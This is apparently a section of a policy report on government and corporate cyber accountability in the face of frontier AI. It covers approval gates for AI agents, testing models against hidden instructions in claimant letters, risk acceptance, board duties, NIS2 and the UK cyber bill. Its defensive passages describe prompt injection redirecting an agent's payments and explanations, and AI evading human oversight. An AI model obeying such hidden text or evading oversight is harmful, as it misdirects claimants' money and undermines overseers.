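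**Human approval.** In June ASD recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for approval, but left each organisation to define "risky". In September it recommended human approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action. The September wording gives departments less freedom to call everything routine, but they still have to decide which actions qualify. Changing payment details, rejecting a claim and sending a letter to a claimant would be sensible actions to include.

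Requiring approval for everything would be expensive. If 2,000 letters arrive each day and a check takes two minutes, staff would spend about 67 hours a day on approvals:

2,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 67

If only 5% of the letters lead to a sensitive action, the total falls to just over three hours. Staff are also more likely to read what they approve when there are fewer approvals. The approval screen should show the proposed change itself, including the old and new account numbers, because the hidden text may also have affected the agent's explanation. The harness should enforce the approval, because an instruction telling the model to ask first could fail like any other instruction.

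**Supplier terms.** If the model comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or a certified host, the department can rely on Home Affairs' assurance about foreign ownership. It still needs contract terms on how the supplier uses the data. ASD recommends that nobody use an organisation's data to train or improve models without the data owners' informed and explicit consent. In September it also recommended allowing a service provider access only through approved tools, from approved network addresses and at approved times, and keeping logs that the provider cannot alter.

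These controls do not require the supplier to warn the department before changing the model, or to keep the old version available. The British code, however, asks developers to help operators assess model changes, for example by offering early access or fixed versions. An Australian department could make that provision binding on the supplier by copying it into their contract.

ASD recommends setting a baseline for how an AI application should behave and watching for deviations. Since September it has also recommended security tests before a system goes live, before any significant change, and at least every six months. It leaves each department to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change. Cybernion argues that adding AI to an assessed system is a material change that requires reassessment, but that does not settle whether replacing one model with another also requires it.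 The British code is clearer, because it tells developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

In practice the department could keep a set of letters with known correct summaries, and another set containing hidden instructions, and run both through every new version before switching. A clean result would have limits. If a model passes all n tests, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is roughly:

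p ≈ 3 / n

Even if the system resisted the hidden instructions in all 300 test letters, the department could not rule out that one in every hundred similar attacks would succeed. Attackers may also try instructions that the test set does not include. The department should therefore keep the access limits and human approvals.

The joint guidance recommends being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well. With a hosted model, this works only while the supplier still offers that version. After that, the department needs to be able to switch the agent off and have staff go back to reading the letters themselves.

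## Who is accountable for cyber risk inside a government body

A department that lets an AI agent read disability claims needs an executive who can approve the agent, fund its safeguards and take responsibility if money goes to the wrong account. The frontier AI advisories tell government bodies to confirm that an executive is accountable for this kind of risk, but leave each body to decide what the confirmation should contain.

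### What a useful confirmation contains

A government body's confirmation of who is accountable for cyber risk should name one person, because members of a committee can each assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. It should also give that person enough authority over money and systems to order a repair or disconnect a server. Naming a deputy secretary in the minutes might satisfy the advisories, but it would not define what the deputy secretary may decide.

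The person then needs a stated risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk the body is prepared to accept. This could be a rule that no internet-facing system may run for more than 48 hours with a flaw under active attack unless the deputy secretary agrees in writing. A general statement such as "We have a low appetite for cyber risk" is much harder for a technician to apply. If the deputy secretary agrees to an exception, the written decision should describe the residual risk, and someone more senior should see it.

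### Accountable heads and the officers below them

Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States all hold the head of a government body accountable for its security. They differ on who makes decisions below that level.

| Country | Accountable head | Main officers | Who accepts a system's residual risk | Who the head answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Accountable authority | Chief security officer (CSO) and chief information security officer (CISO) | CISO or delegate, except for TOP SECRET systems | Minister |
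| New Zealand | Chief executive | A senior executive serving as CISO | Chief executive or delegate | Minister and Public Service Commissioner |
| United Kingdom | Accounting officer | CISO, and a chief digital and information officer | Accounting officer, within limits set centrally | Parliament, and the Technology Risk Group for cyber risk |
| United States | Agency head | Chief information officer (CIO), with a CISO below | A senior "authorizing official" | President, with oversight by OMB and Congress |

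In November 2024, Australia's responsible minister directed the heads of non-corporate Commonwealth entities to comply with the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), according to the PSPF's *Security of government business*. Under an earlier version of the policy, which itlearn's *frameworks Cyber Security* reproduces, the head answers to the minister and decides how much security risk the body will tolerate. The head appoints a chief security officer to oversee all protective security, including people and buildings. The PSPF's *Policy amendment* introduced an exception for bodies with fewer than 100 employees, which can appoint someone just below senior executive rank as long as that person reports directly to the head on security.

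The CISO handles cyber security. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026) recommend that the CISO keep a register of the body's systems, manage a dedicated budget and know about every cyber incident. They also recommend that the CISO report directly to the executive committee and the audit committee, rather than through other executives, because those executives may have conflicts of interest. For example, a CIO whose project is late has a reason to play down its security problems.

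American law puts the CISO in that position. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the agency head must provide protection that matches the risk and the harm a breach could cause, including on systems that contractors run for the agency. The head delegates authority for compliance to the CIO, who appoints a senior information security officer, usually called the CISO. Security must be this officer's primary duty, and the officer must have an office with the "mission and resources" to do the job. NIST's control catalogue uses the same phrase (Open Security Architecture, *PM-02 Information Security Program Leadership Role*). The arrangement keeps security close to the people who run the technology, but an agency head may hear about a problem only after the CIO has decided how to present it.

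New Zealand's agency chief executives are accountable for security under the PSR. GCSB's *The Chief Information Security Officer* (2025) tells agencies to give the CISO role to a member of the senior executive team or someone of equivalent rank. Agencies need not create a new position, since the GCSB regards the title as a more meaningful name for part of an existing security executive's job. A CISO at this level can take part in budget decisions, but one who also runs finance or property may have only a few hours a week for cyber security.

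Each chief executive remains accountable for their agency's cyber risk, and the Government Chief Information Security Officer (GCISO) does not take over any of that accountability.

### The British accounting officer

Britain describes the head's personal duties in the most detail. An accounting officer, usually a department's permanent secretary or an agency's chief executive, is the official who answers to Parliament for how the organisation spends public money. In the Government Cyber Action Plan, the Government Cyber Unit states that this accountability includes personal accountability for cyber risk. Accounting officers must:

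- set a cyber strategy and risk appetite, and make sure the controls that keep the organisation within that appetite work
- appoint a board member with cyber expertise, a CISO, and a chief digital and information officer
- make sure the board regularly hears from both officers
- escalate any risk that exceeds the government-wide appetite

A lead department's accounting officer is also accountable for the cyber risk of the public bodies and sectors the department oversees. For the health department, these include NHS trusts. Every accounting officer must also seek appropriate assurance about suppliers.

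The plan separates these organisational risks from government-wide risks, which are too severe or complex for one body to manage. The permanent secretary of DSIT was to own the government-wide risks as Government Technology Risk Owner and chair a Technology Risk Group that holds accounting officers to account. The Government Cyber Unit manages those risks day to day. According to the UK Government, Bella Powell leads the unit as Government CISO. New Zealand's GCISO does not own risk in this way.

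AI-assisted attacks can fall on both sides of this division. The plan's examples of organisational risk include incorrect settings and attackers of moderate ability. Its examples of government-wide risk include nation-state attackers and known weaknesses that attackers could exploit at scale. An attacker of moderate ability who uses AI agents to find the same incorrect setting in fifty departments belongs in both groups. Each accounting officer would see one local fault, and only the centre could see all fifty. The reporting lines to the Government Cyber Unit therefore matter more than they did when such an attacker could work on only a few targets at once.

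### Who signs for a system

Who decides whether to accept residual risk affects the decision, because a CISO and a business executive face different consequences. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the Information security manual* (2026), an "authorising officer" decides whether a system may operate. This officer is the CISO or a delegate for most systems, and the head of the directorate or a delegate for TOP SECRET systems.

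The directorate based its process on NIST's Risk Management Framework, but NIST gives the decision to an authorizing official, who typically controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it. An American payroll director who refuses to replace an old system may therefore have to sign for the risk of keeping it, while an Australian one can leave the CISO to sign.

A CISO usually understands the technical risk better and has less reason to keep a convenient system running. But the CISO may be unable to fund its replacement, and may not be very senior. When the Protective Security Policy Framework first made the role mandatory, it did not require the CISO to be a senior executive. The Australian Signals Directorate asks only that authorising officers have "an appropriate level of seniority", so a department could let a fairly junior official accept a very large risk.

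### Where chief AI officers fit

Giving the matter to a department's chief AI officer would usually be a mistake, even though the advisories have "AI" in their titles. Attackers can use AI against any of a department's old servers, which chief AI officers rarely control. These officers work mostly on the department's own use of AI.

At Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which wrote the advisory, the Chief Data Officer is both the chief AI officer and the "accountable official" required by government AI policy, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. The first role involves advocating change and overseeing experiments, and the second involves overseeing AI governance and assurance. The department's technology staff provide the secure environment for this work.

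The Department of Social Services divides the work between its CIO, who is the accountable official, a chief AI officer, and a governance committee chaired by the chief operating officer (APS AI Tracker, *Department of Social Services*). This separates the person promoting AI from the person responsible for following AI policy, but it means more meetings and more room for confusion. With either model, the department still needs its CISO to authorise an AI system under the Information Security Manual.

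Deploying an agent involves both the chief AI officer and the CISO. The chief AI officer may know what the agent is for and which team wants it, while the CISO knows what its accounts can reach. Home Affairs keeps a registry of AI technologies, and the Australian Signals Directorate expects CISOs to keep a register of systems. An agent on the first list but not the second may be running without a security review, so comparing the lists every month would be an easy check.

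American chief AI officers have a similar mixture of duties. Under an OMB memorandum of April 2025, they must promote AI adoption and may waive some minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. A system with such a waiver still needs security authorisation under FISMA. According to IDM, a principle added to Australia's manual in March 2026 makes the board or executive committee answerable for secure and supervised use of AI. The chief AI officer and the CISO can then at least take a disagreement to the same body.

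### A payroll system that nobody can patch

Suppose an Australian department pays 12,000 staff using software that runs only on an unsupported operating system. A replacement would take 18 months. The system is not on the internet, but staff can reach it from the office network, and a contractor logs in remotely to maintain it.

| Stage | Who acts | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | System owner, consulting the CISO | Threat and risk assessment |
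| Test the safeguards | The department's assessor or a registered outside assessor | Security assessment report |
| Accept, limit or refuse | CISO as authorising officer | Authorisation, with any limits and expiry date |
| Pay for a replacement | Executive who controls the budget | Plan of action with milestones |
| Review | System owner and CISO | Status report at least once a year |

The system owner is probably the head of human resources or finance. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's guidelines, the owner has to register the system with the CISO, so the CISO should already know about it. The owner also prepares the documents the CISO needs to make a decision, including plans for monitoring the system and responding to an incident.

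The CISO can allow the payroll system to operate indefinitely, allow it with limits, or refuse. Refusing is hard when 12,000 people expect to be paid within two weeks, so in practice the CISO has to choose the limits. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests reducing what a system can do or setting an expiry date for its authorisation. If the department has no other way to pay people, such as a rehearsed manual pay run or an outside payroll service, everyone knows that the CISO will renew the authorisation, so an expiry date puts no pressure on the system's owner.

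The record of the decision should let a successor understand it without asking the person who signed. An entry such as "Legacy risk accepted" is too vague. The record should identify the unsupported software, the safeguards in place, the likely harm to staff and the department, the events that would reopen the decision, and anyone who refused to fund a replacement. Because the operating system is unsupported, the department also needs an approved exception under the Essential Eight.

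In 2025 the CISO might reasonably have accepted the payroll risk for a year, when the safeguards included a security team that checked alerts every morning. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack in the Zero Energy test took 5 hours 18 minutes. An attacker who gained a foothold at 6 pm and matched that time would finish at 11.18 pm, almost nine hours before the team arrived at 8 am. The team still checks alerts as the department described, but the CISO can no longer rely on that check to catch an attack before it finishes.

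Assessments of individual flaws may also be out of date. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate warned that attackers may use AI to combine several less severe vulnerabilities into a serious attack. An assessor who rated three payroll flaws "medium" and therefore left them for later should now check whether an intruder could use them one after another.

A simple calculation can show when to change the decision. Suppose isolating the payroll system behind a separate login gateway costs C each year. Let p be the chance of a serious break-in during the year, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of that chance which isolation removes. On cost alone, isolation is worthwhile if:

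p × r × L > C

If isolation costs $500,000, a break-in would cost $20 million and isolation removes three-quarters of the chance, the break-even point is:

p = 500,000 / (0.75 × 20,000,000) ≈ 3.3%

If the chance of a break-in is 2% a year, isolation saves an expected $300,000 a year, which is less than it costs. At 8%, it saves an expected $1.2 million. Nobody can measure the probability precisely, but the CISO only has to judge whether it is now above or below the break-even point of 3.3%. The estimated loss from a break-in should include the harm to staff whose bank details are stolen, even though the department may not pay for all of it.

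The Australian Signals Directorate already says that new threats may require another look at an authorisation, so the CISO doesn't have to wait for the annual report. A sensible new decision would isolate the payroll system, give the contractor access only during agreed maintenance, and arrange for someone to respond to alerts at night. It would expire after perhaps three months, because models' hacking ability is growing too fast for a yearly review. If the department still will not fund a replacement, the decision should go to the accountable authority, because whoever refuses the money should also sign for the risk.

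In the same situation, a British department's accounting officer would own the risk. If several departments used the same payroll platform, it could become a common dependency, which the Government Cyber Action Plan treats as a government-wide risk. A New Zealand chief executive could not pass the risk to the GCISO in this way.

### Whether naming an executive changes behaviour

British experience suggests that formal accountability is not enough. Permanent secretaries were already accountable for their departments before 2026, yet the Government Cyber Unit wrote in January that existing accountability structures had "failed to achieve the right level of resilience" and that responsibilities for cyber risk were unclear at all levels. It also dropped the target of making all government organisations resilient to known attack methods by 2030. More encouragingly, the Unit reports that a 2024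 policy on lead departments' accountability led them to engage more closely with the security of their arm's-length bodies. This should help, although closer engagement is easier to achieve than better security.

A 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office also shows that an agency can have a named executive and still leave basic work undone. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, had a CISO with the power to make decisions but had not documented the CISO's responsibilities. Services Australia had established its management structures and responsibilities but did not test whether it could restore data from its backups. Two agencies are too few to show how much difference a named executive makes on average.

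Digital Forensics Magazine's *The UK Cyber Action Plan (2026)* (2026) proposes a good test of the British plan, which is whether it changes decisions when a repair is costly, disruptive or politically inconvenient. Replacing the payroll system would be all three. Its owner would gain little, because a successful migration would only mean that people were paid as usual, while a failed one would be front-page news.

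An executive who cannot pay for a repair can do little except record the risk. The £210 million behind the British plan would come to about £450,000 each if split equally among the bodies that the centre oversees. The plan estimates that 28% of government technology is legacy and tells departments to invest in replacing it. It also acknowledges that government organisations lack access to the skills and capacity they need to meet their responsibilities. MacColl, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, doubted that the plan's mechanisms and funding would make a difference (quoted in RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan*, 2026).

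A dedicated security budget, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, only partly solves this problem. It can pay for monitoring and staff, but a new payroll system is normally paid for from somebody else's budget. The CISO needs either a share of that budget or the power to stop new spending on a system until its owner has dealt with the old risks.

**Shared services and suppliers.** A department that outsources a service such as payroll remains accountable for the risk. In Australia, the authorising officer for a commercial service is the CISO of the department that uses it. Where several organisations share a system, they can agree on one authorising officer or decide jointly. Without such an agreement, ten departments sharing a payroll system might each accept a risk that looks modest for their own staff, and nobody would consider the effect of all ten failing to pay people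 on the same day.

The attack on Synnovis, a supplier that processes blood tests for hospitals, halted testing and forced hospitals across London to cancel operations. The Government Cyber Unit makes accounting officers responsible for assurance over suppliers, but in the first phase, which runs to April 2027, its priority for organisations is only to "consider appropriate mechanisms". The unit will deal with the largest suppliers itself through formal partnerships, which is sensible because a small public body has little chance of renegotiating a contract with a global cloud company.

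Turnover weakens accountability because an executive can accept a risk and leave long before anyone exploits it. The British plan had this problem even for government-wide technology risk. It made the permanent secretary of DSIT the owner of that risk six months before DSIT ceased to exist, and the Cabinet Office's notice of the changes did not specify who would take over the role. A department can reduce the problem by having every new executive renew or reject their predecessor's risk acceptances within, say, 30 days. New executives have an unusual incentive to be honest during that period, because any bad news can still be attributed to their predecessor.

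Executives who answer for security also have a reason to make it look better than it is. In the reports for 2024–25, 92% of Australian government entities were rated "effective" overall, but only 79% were for technology security, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*. A minister who saw only the first figure would miss the weaker result in the area that matters most for frontier AI. According to Cyble's summary of the official figures, only 35% of entities reported to the directorate at least half of the cyber incidents they observed. Some of the unreported incidents were probably trivial, but an executive can also lower the number of reported incidents by setting a high threshold for reporting.

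Britain's move to central oversight is meant to prevent cyber risks from staying "known but accepted" indefinitely (Digital Forensics Magazine, 2026). The Technology Risk Group could start by asking each department for its oldest risk acceptance and how many times it has been renewed. A department would find it hard to defend a payroll exception that it had renewed six times.

### Pay, dismissal and honest reporting

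Governments rarely punish executives for poor cyber security until after a serious breach, when it is too late to influence the decisions that could have prevented it. At the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background files on federal employees, the inspector general reported in November 2014 that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid authorisation. The inspector general recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down, and that system owners' performance standards include compliance with FISMA, the federal information security law. The director resigned in July 2015, after intruders had stolen records on more than 21 million people.

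Singapore has held people further down the hierarchy accountable. After attackers stole the data of 1.5 million patients from the public health group SingHealth in 2018, the public agency that ran its technology fined five senior managers, including the agency's own chief executive. It also dismissed a team leader and an incident response manager, neither of whom controlled the budget.

The case for personal consequences is that executives may otherwise have too little reason to fix insecure systems. The owner of a payroll system has to spend money and effort to replace it this year, whereas staff may bear most of the harm from a breach years later. Making part of an executive's performance pay depend on security would give the executive more reason to reduce that risk now and to argue against a budget cut.

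If pay depends on a maturity level and the department scores itself, people may hide problems, because the easiest way to earn the bonus is to score generously. NHS England took the opposite approach in 2024, publishing guidance on a "just culture" for cyber security so that health staff could report mistakes without fearing retribution. The Government Cyber Unit uses this guidance as a model in the same plan that makes accounting officers personally accountable.

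The two approaches are compatible if the consequences depend on conduct rather than on whether a breach happens. British financial regulation already works roughly like this. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB bank's former CIO £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier during a computer migration that left customers unable to access their accounts. The regulator judged him on how he had managed the risk, and the customers' loss of access would not have been enough on its own to justify the fine.

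For a government executive, reasonable steps would include asking for money to replace the payroll system, isolating it in the meantime and telling the minister if the funding did not arrive. An executive who did all that and still suffered a breach should keep their job and bonus. An executive who let the risk acceptance expire without reading it, or removed it from the report to the minister, should be at risk of losing both, even if no attacker found the server.

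## What boards and company directors are asked or required to do

Governments depend on companies to run payroll platforms, cloud services and hospital laboratories, so their security depends partly on what company boards decide. A board oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. Directors approve the budget and can replace a chief executive who neglects security, though they do not normally set details such as the patching schedule. Most of what governments told boards about frontier AI in 2026 was advice, but courts and regulators can use it when they judge directors' conduct. European Union law goes further and makes boards responsible for cyber security in important sectors. British ministers have resisted adding a similar duty to their new cyber security bill.

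### Advice from governments

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed their statement of 22 June to leaders rather than technicians. The six officials who signed it called cyber risk "a core business risk and leadership responsibility" and gave leaders five priorities:

- limit unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need them
- patch faster, especially where operational systems have long update cycles
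- deal with unsupported legacy systems
- restrict who can reach critical systems, using strong authentication and regular reviews
- test incident plans on the assumption that breaches will happen

The signatories acknowledged that none of these actions was new. They also wrote that leaders must be confident their controls will work during a real incident, which is a harder demand. A compliance report may show only that the controls exist, so a director would also need to see the results of a test or rehearsal. The signatories also urged leaders to give security chiefs authority and resources. The statement sets no deadlines, and nobody has to report on whether they followed it.

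In Britain, Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders in April and asked any board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting and regularly after that. They asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials certification and try to extend its requirements to their suppliers, and large organisations to use the Cyber Assessment Framework. They also asked companies to follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on them. The ministers could offer small organisations one material incentive, free cyber insurance with a Cyber Essentials certificate.

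The ministers recommended that boards follow the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, a voluntary code from April 2025. It covers risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and assurance and oversight. Under the Code, directors should receive formal reports on cyber security at least every quarter and make sure the company rehearses its incident plan at least once a year. In their letter, the ministers cited an assessment by the AI Security Institute that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months. A company that rehearses only once a year may therefore be preparing for outdated attacks.

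In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors, a professional body, instead gave boards "threshold questions" to discuss with management under four headings: exposure to AI-enabled attacks, small weaknesses that could combine into a major incident, control of the fundamentals, and the ability to keep operating.

The guidance does not describe what a good answer looks like, and a manager could answer many of the questions with sincere but mistaken reassurance. A board would learn more by also asking for evidence. The table pairs one question from each heading with evidence a board could request.

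| Question in the guidance | Evidence a board could request |
|---|---|
| Which assumptions in our risk assessments might frontier AI invalidate? | The date of each assessment, and how long it assumes an attacker would need |
| Which known weaknesses would be more dangerous if someone exploited them at machine speed? | A test in which the attackers may combine several minor flaws |
| Are we delaying repairs because a weakness seems minor? | A list of overdue repairs, with the age of each and the reason for the delay |
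| If attacks took hours instead of days, could we still detect and respond to them? | Response times from an unannounced exercise outside office hours |

The two bodies also gave boards a timetable similar to the directorate's earlier six steps. It lists incident planning as a short-term priority, whereas in New Zealand's version of those steps it is a medium-term one.

### How advice gains legal weight

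Ignoring voluntary guidance is not an offence, but it can help to prove that a director was careless. Section 174 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires every director to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court starts with what it could expect from a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, then considers the director's own knowledge and experience, which can raise the standard but not lower it. If a board ignores an obvious security weakness, a director who is a former security chief is therefore at greater legal risk than one who is a former head of marketing, though ignorance of computers is not a defence for either.

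The law firm Lewis Silkin argues that the ministers' letter and the NCSC's materials for boards, including the Code, now set a benchmark for what a reasonably diligent director should know. It gives the example of a board that, after a serious attack, is found never to have discussed cyber risk or known that the guidance existed. The firm says weak cyber governance could also breach section 172, which requires directors to promote the company's success and consider long-term consequences and reputation.

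This argument is plausible but untested. Lewis Silkin acknowledges that there has been no landmark case in which a court found a director in breach of section 174 over cyber governance. Such cases are hard to bring because directors owe the duty to the company, so customers cannot use it to sue over their stolen data. The claim must come from the company, or from shareholders or a liquidator acting on its behalf, and boards seldom want to sue their own members. To recover damages, the claimant must also show that the carelessness caused a loss. Directors who read the Code and recorded a sensible reason for departing from it would have a much better defence than directors who never read it.

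Financial regulators have a more direct route, because firms need a licence to do business. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses brokers, fund managers and other financial firms. In ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), dated 8 May, Commissioner Simone Constant told firms that cyber resilience was a core part of their existing obligations. She expected boards to be able to show why they believed their firms were secure, using test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. She also asked each firm to table the letter at its board and risk committees. A firm that does so will have minutes showing that its directors received the warning, which would make it difficult for them to claim later that they didn't know.

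ASIC had already shown that it would enforce these obligations in court. FIIG Securities, a bond broker, had to pay A$2.5 million for cyber security failures after hackers stole client data in 2023. The company paid the penalty, not its directors. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) points out that the case rested on the general obligations of a licence holder. ASIC therefore did not need a special cyber security law, or a rule about AI, to penalise poor controls.

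ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, held nine roundtables in June and July, with more than 600 attendees. One theme was that boards should consider some decisions before a crisis, including how much risk to accept, who has authority to escalate a problem, which services to restore first and how to communicate. An attack that takes only hours may leave no time to call a board meeting. For example, a broker's board could agree in advance that the security chief may shut down the trading platform at 2 am and tell the chief executive afterwards.

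### Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, regulates cyber security in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure. Article 20 applies to the "management bodies" of the organisations it covers, which for a company usually means the board. These bodies must approve the organisation's measures for managing cyber risk and oversee how managers carry them out. Their members must also take training so that they can identify risks and assess whether the measures are suitable. Each member state must make it possible to hold management bodies liable if the organisation breaches its security duties.

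Article 21 lists what the measures put to directors for approval must include, such as incident handling, backups, supply chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. So directors who approve a plan without backups cannot later say they left the matter to the IT department. If they approve nothing, they have breached the duty to approve even if no one attacks the company.

A director's personal liability depends on national law, because a directive sets goals and member states write the rules to meet them. Germany's implementing law, for example, makes managers who breach their duties liable to their own organisation under ordinary company law. This is closer to section 174 than to a fine from a regulator.

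NIS2 has heavier sanctions for the organisation. Member states must set the maximum fine for "essential" entities, which are mostly large organisations in the most critical sectors, at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other enforcement fails, the authorities can also seek to have the chief executive of such an entity temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions. The ban does not apply to public administration bodies, so the head of a ministry does not face it, and Article 20 leaves national rules on the liability of public servants unchanged.

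### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK left the EU before the EU adopted NIS2 and still uses the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which implemented an earlier directive. They apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. A minister told MPs that "we regulate only where we must", in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief.

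The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these regulations to data centres, outside IT providers, more energy companies and important suppliers to regulated organisations, according to Board Agenda's *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation* (2026). An organisation would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, then send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that digital service providers, IT providers and data centre operators would have to identify and inform customers whom the incident had probably harmed.

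The largest fines would be £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover exceeds £425 million:

17 / 0.04 = 425

A company with a turnover of £2 billion could therefore be fined up to £80 million, but its directors would not have to pay any of it personally.

On 24 February 2026, MPs on a Public Bill Committee rejected an amendment that would have given boards duties much like those in Article 20. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that boards approve their organisation's approach to cyber risk, check periodically that suitable measures were in place, and take training. Under his amendment, the board "may be held accountable" if the organisation failed in its security duties. The committee, a small group of MPs that examines a bill in detail, voted against the amendment by nine to two, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause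 16* (2026).

The wording did not specify who would hold the board accountable or what the penalty would be, a weakness that the debate only partly exposed. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative, asked why the clause was necessary when directors were already responsible for their companies. Chadwick replied that the state needed to set more requirements for companies that provide critical infrastructure, and that many witnesses had called board accountability crucial. But he did not explain what the wording would add to existing company law.

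Kanishka Narayan, the minister, agreed that it was necessary to go further on board responsibility. He wanted to do so through secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act), after consulting industry later in the year. The rules would be consistent with the Cyber Assessment Framework, which already calls for clear responsibility at board level. Ministers can update secondary legislation more easily than an act, which helps when the threat is changing quickly. But until they make the rules, regulated companies have only the Code and the general law as a basis for deciding what a board should do.

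In the House of Lords, Baronesses Morgan of Cotes and Kidron proposed a more precise amendment, which peers debated in September. According to the text published by UK Parliament, it would apply when a regulator had reasonable grounds to believe that an organisation had breached a security duty with a senior executive's consent or connivance. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that it also covered neglect. The cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended the Bill without the amendment, citing the fines on organisations and the planned secondary legislation on board governance.

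The table compares these proposals with the laws already in force.

| Rule or proposal | Who could be liable | What would trigger liability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies Act, section 174 | Individual directors, to their company | A director's lack of reasonable care, skill or diligence | In force |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Management bodies, as national law provides | The organisation's breach of its security duties | EU law, which member states apply through national laws |
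| Chadwick's amendment | The board | The organisation's breach of its security duties | Rejected in committee |
| Morgan and Kidron's amendment | Individual senior executives | The organisation's breach, with the executive's consent, connivance or neglect | The government defended the Bill without it |
| The Bill's fines | The organisation | The organisation's breach of its duties | Before Parliament |

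**AI incidents and near misses.** On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore using the Bill and the wider NIS rules to deal with AI risks. It wanted to find ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and would also consider loss of control, in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. Reporting duties for companies that develop AI models are separate.

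Suppose a water company's AI agent tries to change the pressure in a pipe and an ordinary safety control blocks it. Customers notice nothing, and a manager might not mention it to the board. A reporting duty would make it harder to keep the incident within the technical team, and would let other water companies check their own agents.

Deciding which events to report is difficult. The Bill already has tighter triggers that include near misses, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Some peers warned that the wording could swamp regulators with reports. A company may block thousands of suspicious logins a day, many of which could cause harm if the block failed. Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk, wanted longer deadlines so that companies could collect better information, but the government considered the two-stage process sufficient.

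The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The Bill is close to becoming law, but its main requirements for boards depend on regulations that ministers have not yet made.

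Eight days before the November vote, a House of Lords committee warned that the Bill did not introduce the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee wanted ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules.

### The dispute over personal liability

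Supporters of personal liability think advice has failed to hold directors' attention. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, the share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2025. This suggests that several years of general encouragement had little effect, though the 2025 survey took place before the Code came out and so does not show whether the Code has helped.

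Baronesses Kidron and Ludford argued in the Lords that a change of culture has to start at the top, and cited financial regulation and NIS2 as models. Lord Clement-Jones added that highly paid executives should be prepared to carry personal responsibility for security. Bassill, writing from the security chief's point of view, argues that a board whose members may be liable wants to hear bad news early, whereas other boards may encourage the security chief to soften a report before it reaches the audit committee. Bassill adds that liability would also mean a named person had to answer for any decision to accept a risk.

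The financial argument is that the people who refuse to pay for security, in companies as in government bodies, often do not bear the cost of a breach. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, Board Agenda reports, including losses at suppliers and dealers that had no say in the carmaker's security budget. A fine on the company would cost its shareholders money, while the executives responsible might already have left. However, the Bill does not cover carmaking or ordinary retail, so adding personal liability to it would not have put the boards of Jaguar Land Rover or Marks & Spencer at risk.

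A personal penalty would be more likely to cost a director money than a claim for damages. A company can buy insurance that covers its directors against a negligence claim under section 174 of the Companies Act, but the Act does not let it reimburse a director for a penalty owed to a regulator.

Opponents expect some of the extra attention to produce paperwork instead of security. Bradley Thomas, a Conservative MP, warned of "window dressing" by directors who lack technical knowledge and rely on reports from staff below board level. Chadwick's answer was compulsory training. Training might help directors notice that a report lacks test results, but it will not teach them to check a firewall. ASIC's emphasis on independent evidence addresses the problem better, because a director does not need to be an engineer to ask who ran a test and whether the system passed.

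Fear of liability could also discourage people from joining the boards of essential services. Bassill calls this a standard objection and rejects it. Neither side in the British debate offered good evidence on recruitment, and the effect could differ between a large bank and a small water company that pays its directors modestly. When an MP asked Jill Broom of the trade body techUK about a statutory board duty, she said there was "an argument for it" but noted that the Bill would bring only a few more organisations under cyber regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate*.

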